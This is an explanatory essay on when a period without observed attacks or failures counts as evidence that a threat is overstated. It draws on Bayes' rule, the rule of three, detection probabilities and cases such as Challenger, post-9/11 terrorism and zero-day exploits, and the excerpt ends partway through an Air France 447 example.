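# When the absence of observed attacks is evidence that a threat is overstated

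## What can be inferred from the fact that nothing has happened?

Governments, security experts and researchers often warn of attacks that don't happen, and after a while other people conclude that the warnings exaggerated the danger. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance. Logic textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, although scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative results, as Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir note in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005). It is a bad argument to say that ghosts exist because nobody has proved they don't, but it may be a good one to say that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, if somebody ran proper tests.

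Here, "silence" means a period in which nobody has publicly recorded an attack or failure of the predicted kind. A threat is "overstated" if it is claimed to be more likely, sooner or more severe than the evidence supports.

A well-argued example comes from the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks. In *Is There Still a Terrorist Threat?* (2006), the political scientist John Mueller asked why al Qaeda had not struck the United States again if attacks were as easy and terrorists as competent as officials maintained. Nobody was derailing trains or poisoning the food supply. He answered that few terrorists, if any, were in the country, and that Americans had greatly exaggerated the danger at home.

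### Probability, timing and severity

Mueller reports that in 2003 a group of 200 senior officials and business executives thought a terrorist strike more devastating than 9/11 was likely before the end of 2004. That forecast combines a probability ("likely"), a date and a level of harm, and we can infer very different things about each from the absence of such a strike.

The predicted date passed without an attack, so the timing was wrong. The probability may have been wrong too, but one miss cannot establish that, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The absence of an attack shows almost nothing about how severe one would be. Evidence of severity has to come from attacks that took place, such as the Madrid train bombings of 2004, which killed 191 people, compared with nearly 3,000 on 9/11. But a handful of smaller attacks is a poor guide to the worst one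 possible.

When a predicted attack does not happen, forecasters can also move the date. Many counterterrorism officials expected al Qaeda to strike before the American election of November 2004. When it did not, some commentators took a new tape from Osama bin Laden as a sign that the group had been too weak to attack before the vote and was gathering resources to do so months later. Such a revision changes the predicted timing but not the estimated probability of an attack. It may be reasonable once, but if a forecaster makes it every time, the absence of attacks can hardly count as evidence against the forecast.

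### Four explanations of silence

A period without observed attacks may mean that the threat is small because few people both want to carry out the attack and are able to. Observers may also have missed attacks or mistaken them for something else. Attackers may exist who could not strike yet or did not want to, or precautions may have worked.

The absence of attacks supports the charge of exaggeration only if the explanation is that there is little threat. If precautions prevented the attacks, the warnings may have been right, and removing the precautions because no attacks have been observed may lead to attacks.

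Mueller's essay is useful because it considers the rival explanations one by one. A bombing is hard to miss, so the worry was about undetected attackers. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, said in 2003 that the greatest threat came from al Qaeda cells the bureau had not yet identified. Intelligence estimates in 2002 had put as many as 5,000 al Qaeda terrorists and supporters in the country. By 2005, after more than three years of well-funded searching, the FBI conceded in a secret report that it had not found a single true sleeper cell. This is probably better evidence than the absence of attacks, because the FBI was looking hard for such cells.

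If the terrorists were biding their time, a five-year wait would need some special reason, because the 9/11 attacks took about two years to prepare and the Madrid bombings less than six months. Al Qaeda's leaders also didn't act as if they were waiting. In 2003 they promised attacks in eleven named countries, and by 2006 bombs had gone off in four of them. Mueller answers the suggestion that the fighting in Iraq was keeping terrorists busy by pointing out that sympathisers had still carried out attacks in Spain, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other places.

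Mueller questions whether precautions explain the absence of attacks since 9/11, pointing out that the United States also suffered no international terrorist attack in the five years before it, when the government was doing much less to prevent one. Defences would also have to be nearly perfect to explain the complete absence of attacks, because one or two people with a gun can terrorise a city, as the Washington sniper attacks showed in 2002. But the earlier five years without an attack ended in 9/11. Someone who argued in August 2001 that the lack of attacks showed the threat was overstated would have had a record as long as Mueller's to cite, even though the plot was almost complete by then.

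The explanations can also be true together. The journalist Timothy Noah's 2009 Slate series on the same quiet period describes 9/11 as a foolhardy plan that succeeded through luck, which fits the view that there was little threat. But it also cites an estimate that the American invasion of Afghanistan killed nearly 80% of al Qaeda's members based there, which suggests a countermeasure worked. Mueller doubts that the invasion explains much, since the Madrid bombers had never been to Afghanistan. The two explanations could both be true if the invasion crippled the central organisation and few independent plotters lived in the United States.

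### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory gives a way to say how much each of these considerations matters. Odds are another way of writing a probability: a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The "prior odds" are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before the new evidence counts. The "likelihood ratio" is how probable the evidence is on one hypothesis divided by how probable it is on the other. Bayes' rule connects them:

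new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Write T for "the threat is real", not-T for "it is not", and S for silence. P(S | T) is then the probability of silence if the threat is real, and the rule becomes:

P(T | S) / P(not-T | S) = [P(T) / P(not-T)] × [P(S | T) / P(S | not-T)]

The probability that T and S are both true equals both P(T | S) × P(S) and P(S | T) × P(T), so these two products are equal. The same is true with not-T in place of T. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(S) and gives the rule.

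Suppose you think there is a 75% chance that your keys are in your bag, but you look and do not find them. If the keys are somewhere else, you are certain not to find them in the bag, so the likelihood ratio is the chance of missing them when they are there.

| What you do | Chance of finding nothing if the keys are in the bag | Likelihood ratio | New probability that they are in the bag |
|---|---|---|---|
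| Do not look | 100% | 1 | 75% |
| Glance inside | 90% | 0.9 | 73% |
| Rummage | 20% | 0.2 | 38% |
| Empty it onto the table | 1% | 0.01 | 3% |

"I haven't found them" is true in every row, and it is worth anything from nothing to near-certainty.

For anyone not already certain either way, seeing no attacks lowers the probability that a threat is real exactly when seeing none is less probable if the threat is real than if it is not. This is because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of those two probabilities. If they are equal, the odds stay the same. If seeing no attacks is more probable under a real threat, perhaps because attackers go quiet before they strike, it raises the probability of the threat.

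If there is no threat, it is more or less certain that no attacks will be observed. If the threat is real, the absence of observed attacks must have one of the other explanations, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those explanations. As a second example, suppose the threat is initially as likely to be real as not. Suppose also that, if it is real, there is a 40% chance that attackers would not be ready or willing in the period, a 30% chance that precautions would stop them and a 10% chance that they would attack without being noticed. The probability of observing no attacks is then 80% if the threat is real, so observing none lowers the probability of the threat only from 50% to 44%. If the three figures were 10%, 5% and 5% instead, it would fall to 17%.

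In these terms, Mueller argues for most of his essay that those three numbers are small. A reader who accepts his whole argument may still disagree with his conclusion, because it also depends on the prior odds. Someone who began 90% sure of the threat and accepts the lower figures would end up 64% sure.

Two of the inputs are harder to estimate than the example suggests. The first is the chance that attackers would have struck within the period, which depends on the attack rate (the expected number of attacks per year, noticed or not). The second is the chance that an attack went unseen, which depends on the detection probability (the chance that somebody would notice it, recognise it as an attack and report it).

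### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People who want to resist an argument from silence often quote the motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to an 1895 dispute about whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders to England. A sceptic had asked where the glacier's moraine was, the bank of debris that ice leaves at its furthest edge. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied with the motto, which he credited to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence when he objected to the theory that the sea had once covered the land. He said the sea should have left traces in innumerable places, and geologists had found hardly any.

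The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false if taken literally. The philosopher Elliott Sober showed this in 2009 with the example of fossils. Finding a fossil intermediate between two species would be evidence that they share an ancestor. An expedition that digs for one either finds it or does not, so the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to one on each hypothesis. If common ancestry makes finding the fossil more probable, it must make not finding it less probable. Strevens (2008), replying to Sober in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, uses the name "risk principle" for the rule that a test that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to count against it.

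Sober adds that the evidence is often very weak, which explains the motto's appeal. Suppose an expedition has one chance in a thousand of finding a fossil of a creature if the creature existed. Finding the fossil proves that the creature lived. Finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.999, which few people would distinguish from no evidence at all. If the expedition's truck breaks down on the way, it learns nothing about the creature, and both philosophers leave such cases out of the dispute.

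In medicine, a statistically non-significant trial result can be anything from no evidence to strong evidence that a treatment has no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample-size calculation required 1,800. If a worthwhile difference existed, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result. By the usual convention, a trial of two equally good treatments also has about a 5% chance of producing one. A non-significant result was therefore about 95% likely whether or not there was a worthwhile difference. That is a likelihood ratio of about one, so non-significance alone was not evidence either way, but the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Well-designed trials can provide much stronger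 evidence. Wonder (2023), in *Evidence of lack of treatment efficacy derived from statistically non-significant results*, summarises a *JAMA* analysis of 169 non-significant trial results. In about half of them, the data favoured "no effect" over a clinically meaningful effect by more than 100 to 1.

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives three conditions for treating a failure to find something as evidence against a hypothesis. First, the reasoner must not already be certain of the hypothesis. Second, what the reasoner looks for must be more likely to be found if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. This condition fails when nobody looks, because then nobody finds anything in either case. Third, the reasoner must take account of everything else they know. Snow without bear tracks around a cabin is normally evidence that no bear came by, but not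 if you know that your friend in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks. Similarly, if a company conceals every break-in to its computers, the absence of reported break-ins is not evidence that none occurred.

This last condition is the most useful part of Stephens's account for judging threats, because it brings in what is known about concealment, delay and precautions. Looking is also a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a picnic organiser who reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". That is a good reason to expect Smith if everyone has replied to the invitation, but no reason if nobody has. Stephens himself says that his conditions do not determine how much one's belief should change.

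Strevens thinks the motto is about that gap. On this reading, it means that absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, the kind whose weight investigators can agree on. Everyone accepts that an unsuccessful dig is slight evidence that the creature never existed. How much it counts depends on where the creature lived, how readily its bones would fossilise and whether the expedition dug in the right place, and experts differ on all of these. A successful dig avoids this problem because, whatever experts believe about those factors, a creature that never existed leaves no fossils. Strevens offers this interpretation without defending it. It implies that no amount of fruitless searching, short of a complete search, would ever be scientific evidence that something does not exist, and he grants that this may go "a little too far".

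Two analysts can agree that five quiet years count against a threat while one puts the likelihood ratio at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and the lack of attacks alone doesn't show which of them is right. But if even the more worried analyst accepts that a real threat would have produced a visible attack at least half the time, then the lack of attacks at least halves the odds that the threat is real for both of them, provided that they start from the same evidence about everything else.

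Brewer argues that investigators should treat absence as evidence even where they had little chance of finding anything, because doing so raises new questions. Some geologists, for example, infer from the lack of certain rocks that plate tectonics started late in the Earth's history. Their opponents then have to explain whether the rocks never formed or were destroyed by erosion, and both possibilities can be investigated. Raising new questions is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. Under this approach, someone who still believed in a threat after a long period without observed attacks would have to say whether the attacks went unseen, the attackers are waiting or the defences stopped them, and then look for the traces that each would leave.

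## How much does a quiet period lower the estimated risk?

The simplest way to calculate the probability of a quiet period under a real threat is to treat attacks as random events with a constant average rate. We will assume for now that somebody notices every attack.

### Attacks at a constant rate

Write λ for the attack rate, so that λ = 0.1 means one attack every ten years on average. Divide T years into n short intervals. The chance of an attack in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without an attack is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

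P(no attacks in T years) = e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that the rate stays the same and that one attack makes the next neither more nor less likely.

Here is a worked example with four forecasts:

| Forecast | Chance of 5 quiet years | Chance of 20 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| One attack a year | 0.7% | About 1 in 500 million |
| One in 10 years | 61% | 14% |
| One in 20 years | 78% | 37% |
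| One in 50 years | 90% | 67% |

A quiet period of five years is about 116 times as likely if attacks average one every 20 years as it is if they average one a year. It is only 1.5 times as likely at one attack every 50 years as at one every 10, so someone who initially thought those two rates equally likely would end up 60% sure of the lower one.

The likelihood ratio between two rates is e raised to the power of their difference times T. It reaches 20 to 1 when the difference times T is about 3, which takes three years for the first pair of forecasts and 37 years for the second. Reaching the same ratio between one attack in 100 years and one in 500 would take almost four centuries. The five quiet years that Mueller wrote about are therefore strong evidence against officials' forecasts of attacks every few months, but hardly any evidence against a forecast of another 9/11 once in a generation.

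The constant-rate model fits the outbreak of wars fairly well. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examined 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and the gaps between their starts were statistically indistinguishable from those that a constant rate would produce. The paper also tested whether the "long peace" after the Second World War shows that large wars have become less likely. A large war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. But in simulations that assumed no change, 62% of the histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The post-war pattern would have to last about another 100 years to become statistically significant. A test that needs so long could easily miss a real fall in the rate, so this result is not evidence that nothing changed.

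The formula still works if the rate varies, as long as λT is replaced with the total number of attacks expected over the period. But then a quiet period limits only the average rate. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an analysis of nuclear deterrence, Hellman thinks that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of the total risk of nuclear war over 66 years. An average over those years is a poor guide to the danger in the next crisis.

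### The rule of three

Often there are no rival forecasts to compare, and people just want to know how high the risk could be. If an event has a chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the probability of an event that has not happened in n trials, known as the "rule of three". For T years without an attack, the upper bound is about 3/T attacks a year, so five quiet years cannot exclude a rate of about 0.6 attacks a year.

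Doctors use the rule to interpret records with no adverse events. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications after keyhole operations. They stated the rule for groups of more than 30 patients.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive the new one had none. The upper bound is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of no serious reactions in 167 patients.

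The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the risk is the same in each and that nobody misses an event. The "95%" means that if the risk were as high as 3/n, a clean record would have a 5% chance, not that the risk is probably near 3/n. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, treat the bound as a worst case and propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate. After 100 patients without harm, the best estimate is 0.4%, while the bound is 3%.

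### Laplace's rule of succession

In the 18th century Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the "rule of succession", which gives a single estimate of the chance that an event will happen in the next trial. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If it has never happened, the estimate is 1/(n + 2).

The derivation for zero events starts from the assumption that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally probable. The chance of n trials without the event is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). Likewise, the chance of n + 1 trials without it is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + 2), the chance that n trials without the event are followed by one more. The chance that the event occurs on the next trial is therefore 1/(n + 2).

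After five quiet years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one in seven chance of an attack in the sixth. It gives the same answer for any kind of attack, however plausible or far-fetched, because it assumes we began knowing only that an attack could either happen or not. It also starts with even odds that the yearly chance of an attack is above one half. Laplace knew these assumptions were unrealistic. When he applied the rule to the sunrise, he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident of seeing it again than the rule suggests.

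For the contrast agent, the rule gives 1/169, or 0.6%, four times the risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what doctors already know. Their prior has an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate falls to 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

That fall is surprisingly large for so few patients because the prior puts most of its weight very close to zero. Another beta prior with the same average, but with a first parameter of 1 instead of 0.042, puts less weight near zero. With that prior, the estimate falls only from 0.15% to 0.12%. When nothing has happened, the estimate depends mostly on what people believed beforehand, so they should argue about those beliefs openly.

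Choosing the highest plausible figure isn't always cautious either. Overestimating the rate of false alarms, for example, makes people too quick to dismiss a real one. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The chance that she had the disorder was about 2% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, and about 5% using the statisticians' own lower estimate.

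### Low frequency and high severity

Expected annual harm is the attack rate multiplied by the harm from each attack, and a quiet period limits only the rate. For example, thirty quiet years give an upper bound of 0.1 attacks a year. If an attack would kill 100 people, the expected toll is at most 10 deaths a year. If it would kill a million, the upper bound is 100,000 deaths a year, and it would take 300,000 quiet years to reduce that to 10.

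Hellman counts 66 years of nuclear deterrence from 1955 without a nuclear war and concludes that the annual risk of one is probably below 10%. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 4.5%. His own estimate is about 1% a year, to within a factor of about three. At 1% a year, there is a 52% chance of going 66 years without a nuclear war, so the absence of one is not surprising. But at that rate, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would be more likely than not to see one.

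Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, goes further and puts the probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50%. If the probability was 50%, peace was half as likely as it would have been with no risk, so the absence of war favors no risk over a 50% risk by a likelihood ratio of only two. That is little to set against evidence from actual crises and false alarms.

### Exposure

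In these formulas, n measures exposure, which is the time or number of occasions on which the attack could have happened under conditions like today's. If nobody had the means to carry out an attack until four years ago, fifty years without one count as only four years of exposure, and the upper bound is 0.75 attacks a year, not 0.06. Similarly, a thousand safe test runs of an old AI model may be weak evidence about the safety of a new one.

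After a change in capability, therefore, some or all of the evidence from earlier quiet years no longer applies. Suppose a new tool makes attacks five times as frequent but changes nothing else. Twenty quiet years before the tool then count as much as four quiet years after it. If the tool makes possible a kind of attack that nobody could attempt before, the earlier years provide no evidence about that kind.

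A change made for another reason can unintentionally alter the risk. NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the space shuttle's fuel tank so that it could stop using Freon. According to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), more debris then struck the shuttle, and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. Dozens of earlier flights had returned safely, but none had used the new foam.

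Conditions can also improve. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he counts about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running the main engines, with 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. If the failure rate had been constant, at least 13 would have fallen in the first half only about 1% of the time. Engineers had been finding and fixing faults, so the average over the whole record would have overstated the current risk.

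Safe operation alone does not lower the risk. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a NASA analysis made with thirty years of hindsight, Hamlin (2011) finds that the risk of losing a shuttle barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed those causes.

### Precursors

The absence of large attacks is more reassuring if small ones are missing too. A "precursor" is a smaller or failed event that comes from the same process as the feared one. The computer date failures of 1999 may have been precursors to Y2K. Suppose that small attacks are 100 times as common as large ones, and that ten years pass without even a small one. By the rule of three, the rate of small attacks is at most 0.3 a year, so the rate of large ones is at most about 0.003 a year. It would take 1,000 years without a large attack to establish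 the same bound directly.

All of the extra reassurance comes from the assumed ratio. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) looked at 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. One such ratio, the share of attacks that killed at least ten people, stayed at about 8% even though the number of attacks a year rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of Iraq and Afghanistan.

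The ratio is much harder to estimate for the largest attacks. Clauset and Woodard left 9/11 out of the data, fitted several curves to the rest and estimated how often an attack that large should occur. Their estimates ranged from one in 29,000 deadly attacks to one in 111,000, and they could not tell from the data which curve was right. Over the whole period, that meant an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11. Those chances are consistent with their suggestion that large and small attacks may come from the same process, but the ratio remains uncertain by a factor of about four.

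The ratio also differs between kinds of attack. A larger share of attacks are very deadly when they involve unconventional weapons than when they involve guns, knives or explosives, so a ratio from bombings is not a reliable estimate for biological weapons. Paddock (2013) reports in *Editorial*, the introduction to the journal's discussion of the work, that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. Clauset and Woodard say it would be foolish to believe this in a very strong sense, but they think it is justified for the whole world over decades.

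The bound of 0.003 can fail even if the historical ratio was right. Suppose some groups plan large attacks without practising on small ones. Ten years without small attacks is then no evidence about those groups. The only evidence is that they have not carried out a large attack in that time, which limits their rate to 0.3 a year. Before relying on the absence of small attacks, an analyst needs a reason to think that the feared attackers would have carried some out first.

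If precursors do occur, they can show that a clean record is misleading. Concorde had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst, a fuel tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft came down. Hellman notes that Concorde's tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and that more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps had therefore happened repeatedly, and engineers could have estimated the chances of the last two from data on other aircraft.

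Hellman treats nuclear crises in the same way. One crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, multiplied by President Kennedy's estimate of between one in three and even odds of war, gives an annual risk of between 0.5% and 0.8%. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, which would give 0.015% a year. Using precursors replaces one unknown probability with several, and participants in the same crisis can disagree about the chance that it escalates by a factor of up to fifty.

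Analysts may also miss some paths to disaster. The first full risk assessment of American nuclear reactors predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of operating a reactor. Benjamin and colleagues compare that with the three that occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. They judge that only one of the three, Fukushima, happened in a way the assessment had covered.

### Challenger and the evidence of past success

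Challenger broke up on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, after 24 successes. Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 successes could not settle this disagreement. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the engineers' figure was right and almost 100% if the managers' was, a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 24 safe flights is about 12%. The history of other solid-fuel rockets was better evidence, as 121 out of nearly 2,900 had failed. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate of such rockets to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

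There were also precursors. On several flights, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The rings were not designed to erode at all, but officials accepted the damage, partly because the earlier flights had returned safely. When gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, they called this a safety factor of three, because a ring in a test had failed only when cut through the full radius. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam that cracks a third of the way through under normal load, which means the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing.

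He also compared the argument from past success to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next". Surviving is weak evidence that the gun is empty if you don't know whether it was loaded, but if you saw the bullet go in and someone spins the cylinder before every shot, surviving doesn't change your estimate of the risk. NASA was in the second situation, because it could already see from the erosion that the danger was real.

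This mistake seems to be common. Dillon and Tinsley argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer after them (*How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, 2008). With a colleague, they later found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to take greater risks (quoted in Schneier, *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, 2015).

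Even the engineers were probably too optimistic. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper account of NASA's hindsight analysis, which put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen. Those figures imply about a 7% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The run of successes favoured the engineers' figure over the hindsight one by about 11 to 1, and the loss of Challenger then shifted the odds back by a factor of 10.

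## Would the attacks have been noticed?

The calculations so far have assumed that somebody notices every attack. In practice, an attack counts as observed only if somebody notices its effect, such as a sick patient or a broken machine, and somebody realises that an attacker caused it. Whoever knows this then has to report it, and the report has to reach the person judging the threat.

An attack can go undetected, be mistaken for an accident, or never be widely reported. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev) notes that Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, escaped detection for 17 months. When members of a cult put salmonella in Oregon salad bars in 1984, health officials noticed the outbreak but at first blamed food handlers. A company that discovers a break-in may keep it secret, or the news may appear only in a trade journal that few people read.

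Suppose that noticing, recognising and reporting an attack each have an 80% chance of success if the previous step succeeded. The detection probability is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Someone who would come across only 80% of the reports has a 41% chance of learning about a given attack.

### Attack rate times detection probability

If attacks happen at a rate λ and each has a chance d of detection, then detected attacks happen at a rate λd. The probability of silence over T years becomes

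P(no detected attacks in T years) = e^(−λdT)

Silence therefore limits only the product of the attack rate and the detection probability. For example, twenty quiet years give an upper bound of 0.15 detected attacks a year by the rule of three. The bound on actual attacks depends on d:

| Detection probability | Upper bound on attacks per year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 1.5 |
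| 1% | 15 |

One attack a year with a 5% chance of detection leads to one observed attack every 20 years on average, the same rate as one attack every 20 years that is always detected. Waiting longer doesn't distinguish the two cases, so an analyst needs separate evidence about the detection probability.

Small attacks are usually harder to detect than large ones, which weakens the argument that large attacks must be rare because nobody has seen small ones. In the earlier example, ten years without an observed small attack implied at most 0.003 large attacks a year. If observers detect only one small attack in ten, that upper limit rises to 0.03.

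### Arguments from silence

Historians face a similar problem when a document does not mention an event. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, reports the conditions that John Lange proposed in 1966 for inferring that the event did not happen. The document's writer must have intended to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one that the writer could not have overlooked.

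An official register of plane crashes probably meets these conditions, but the letters of Paul of Tarsus, which Duncan discusses, probably do not. They leave out most of what the gospels say about Jesus's life, including the parables, the miracles and the trial. Paul was not writing a biography and may have known much more than he had reason to mention, so these omissions do not show that he was unaware of the events and teachings he left out.

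Duncan's other example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears at night and the stable's dog does not bark. Holmes infers that the dog knew the thief. But he assumed the dog was quiet only because no witness mentioned a bark, and he did not check whether the thief had drugged the dog as well as the stable boy. Similarly, people who infer from a lack of news reports that no attacks have occurred often assume both that reporters would have heard about any alarm and that the alarms were working.

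Victims rarely intend to publish a complete list of the attacks they suffer. Madsen and Yousefi, who model when it is reasonable to draw conclusions from a source's silence, suggest that silence often reflects conflicting motives. A bank that has lost money to hackers may want to warn other banks but also to keep its customers. A bank's silence is better evidence that it has had no such losses if the law requires it to report them and regulators check that it does.

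### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who say that an attack has never happened have not searched any records. They assume they would have heard about it. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls this kind of support for a belief "coverage". As Levy (2026) explains in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, a belief has coverage if the believer's community includes people who would reliably and quickly discover the fact in question and report it, and if their reports would reach the believer.

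In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg gives the Eiffel Tower as an easy case. If you haven't heard that it has collapsed, it probably hasn't. But a well-informed friend of his used the same reasoning to deny that extreme poverty had fallen sharply over two decades. The friend was sure he would have heard about the decline, although the news had given it little attention.

Levy adds that coverage fails for minor or obscure matters. If scientists revised the date of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini, most people would never find out. Most people would hear about a bombing in a capital city, as they would about the collapse of the Eiffel Tower, but probably not about a break-in to a small water company's computers. Levy also points out that people can be wrong about whether they have coverage, and that their situation may feel the same to them either way. One way to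 check is to take a list of incidents that specialists know about and count how many you had heard of.

### Zero-day attacks

Investigators can sometimes go back and measure how many attacks they missed. A "zero-day attack" exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so defenders have no patch for it and antivirus programs don't recognise the attack. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) used records from 11 million computers whose owners had let the security company Symantec log the programs they downloaded. The researchers searched these records for files that Symantec had since learned to recognise as malicious, and checked when each had first appeared. They identified a zero-day attack when a file that exploited a flaw was in circulation before the flaw became public.

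"Before We Knew It", a 2012 study, identifies 18 flaws that attackers used between 2008 and 2011 before the flaws were public. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. The true durations may be longer, because the study's logs began only in February 2008. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study. But the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 machines and escaped detection for more than two months.

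Experts had previously identified only seven of the 18 flaws as zero-days, which suggests a detection probability of about 39%. Bilge and Dumitras conclude that there may have been more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought. Even 39% may be too high, because their method cannot find attacks on flaws that nobody disclosed. It also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including some used through web pages or against a few chosen targets. The data are at least 15 years old and cover only computers with Symantec's software, so the figures may not hold for attacks today.

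Delays in discovery make a lack of reported attacks weaker evidence, even if every attack eventually comes to light. Suppose that attacks stay hidden for 312 days on average, and that a hidden attack has the same chance of being discovered each day. A year without reports would then be only as informative as about 150 days in which every attack was noticed immediately, because many attacks from recent months would still be hidden. Five years without reports would be equivalent to about four years of immediate detection.

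Lists of incidents have the same limitation. Project Zero, a security team at Google, says its list of zero-days covers "publicly known cases of detected zero-day exploits". If the list grows faster, attackers may have become more active or defenders may have become better at catching them.

### The floor on reassurance

So far we have treated the detection probability as known. Often people do not know whether they could detect an attack at all, which limits how much the absence of observed attacks can reassure them.

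Suppose a threat is 50% likely to be real. If it is real, it is equally likely to be visible, with a 90% chance that somebody sees it in each period, or completely invisible. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities:

| Quiet periods | No threat | Visible threat | Invisible threat | Threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 3% | 32% | 35% |
| 2 | 66% | 0.3% | 33% | 34% |
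| Very many | 67% | 0% | 33% | 33% |

One quiet period almost rules out a visible threat and lowers the probability of a real threat to about 35%. Further silence can't lower it below one third, because silence is just as likely with an invisible threat as with no threat.

An attack that nobody can see this year will probably be just as hard to see next year, so the chances of detecting it in different periods aren't independent. On average, each period has a 45% chance of revealing a real threat. Treating those chances as independent would reduce the probability of the threat to about 0.25% after ten quiet periods, which is too low.

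If a real threat has a probability u of being invisible, the likelihood ratio from silence can never fall below u. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the threat is real cannot get below about 9% if u is 10%, or below about 1% if u is 1%. If the attacks are very hard to see but not invisible, silence eventually counts against the threat, but slowly. With a 1% chance of detection per period, it takes about 300 quiet periods for the ratio to fall to 0.05.

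Trying a new detection method usually provides evidence faster than waiting. Suppose that, after many quiet periods, investigators try a method that has an 80% chance of revealing the invisible kind of threat, and they find nothing. The probability that the threat is real falls from 33% to 9%. The FBI's search for sleeper cells was a test of this kind.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, with 228 people on board. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon that should have started sending sound signals when it touched water. Two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days, mainly along the planned route, and heard nothing. In August, investigators used sonar to search an area the ships had not covered and found nothing. A larger sonar search in spring 2010 also failed.

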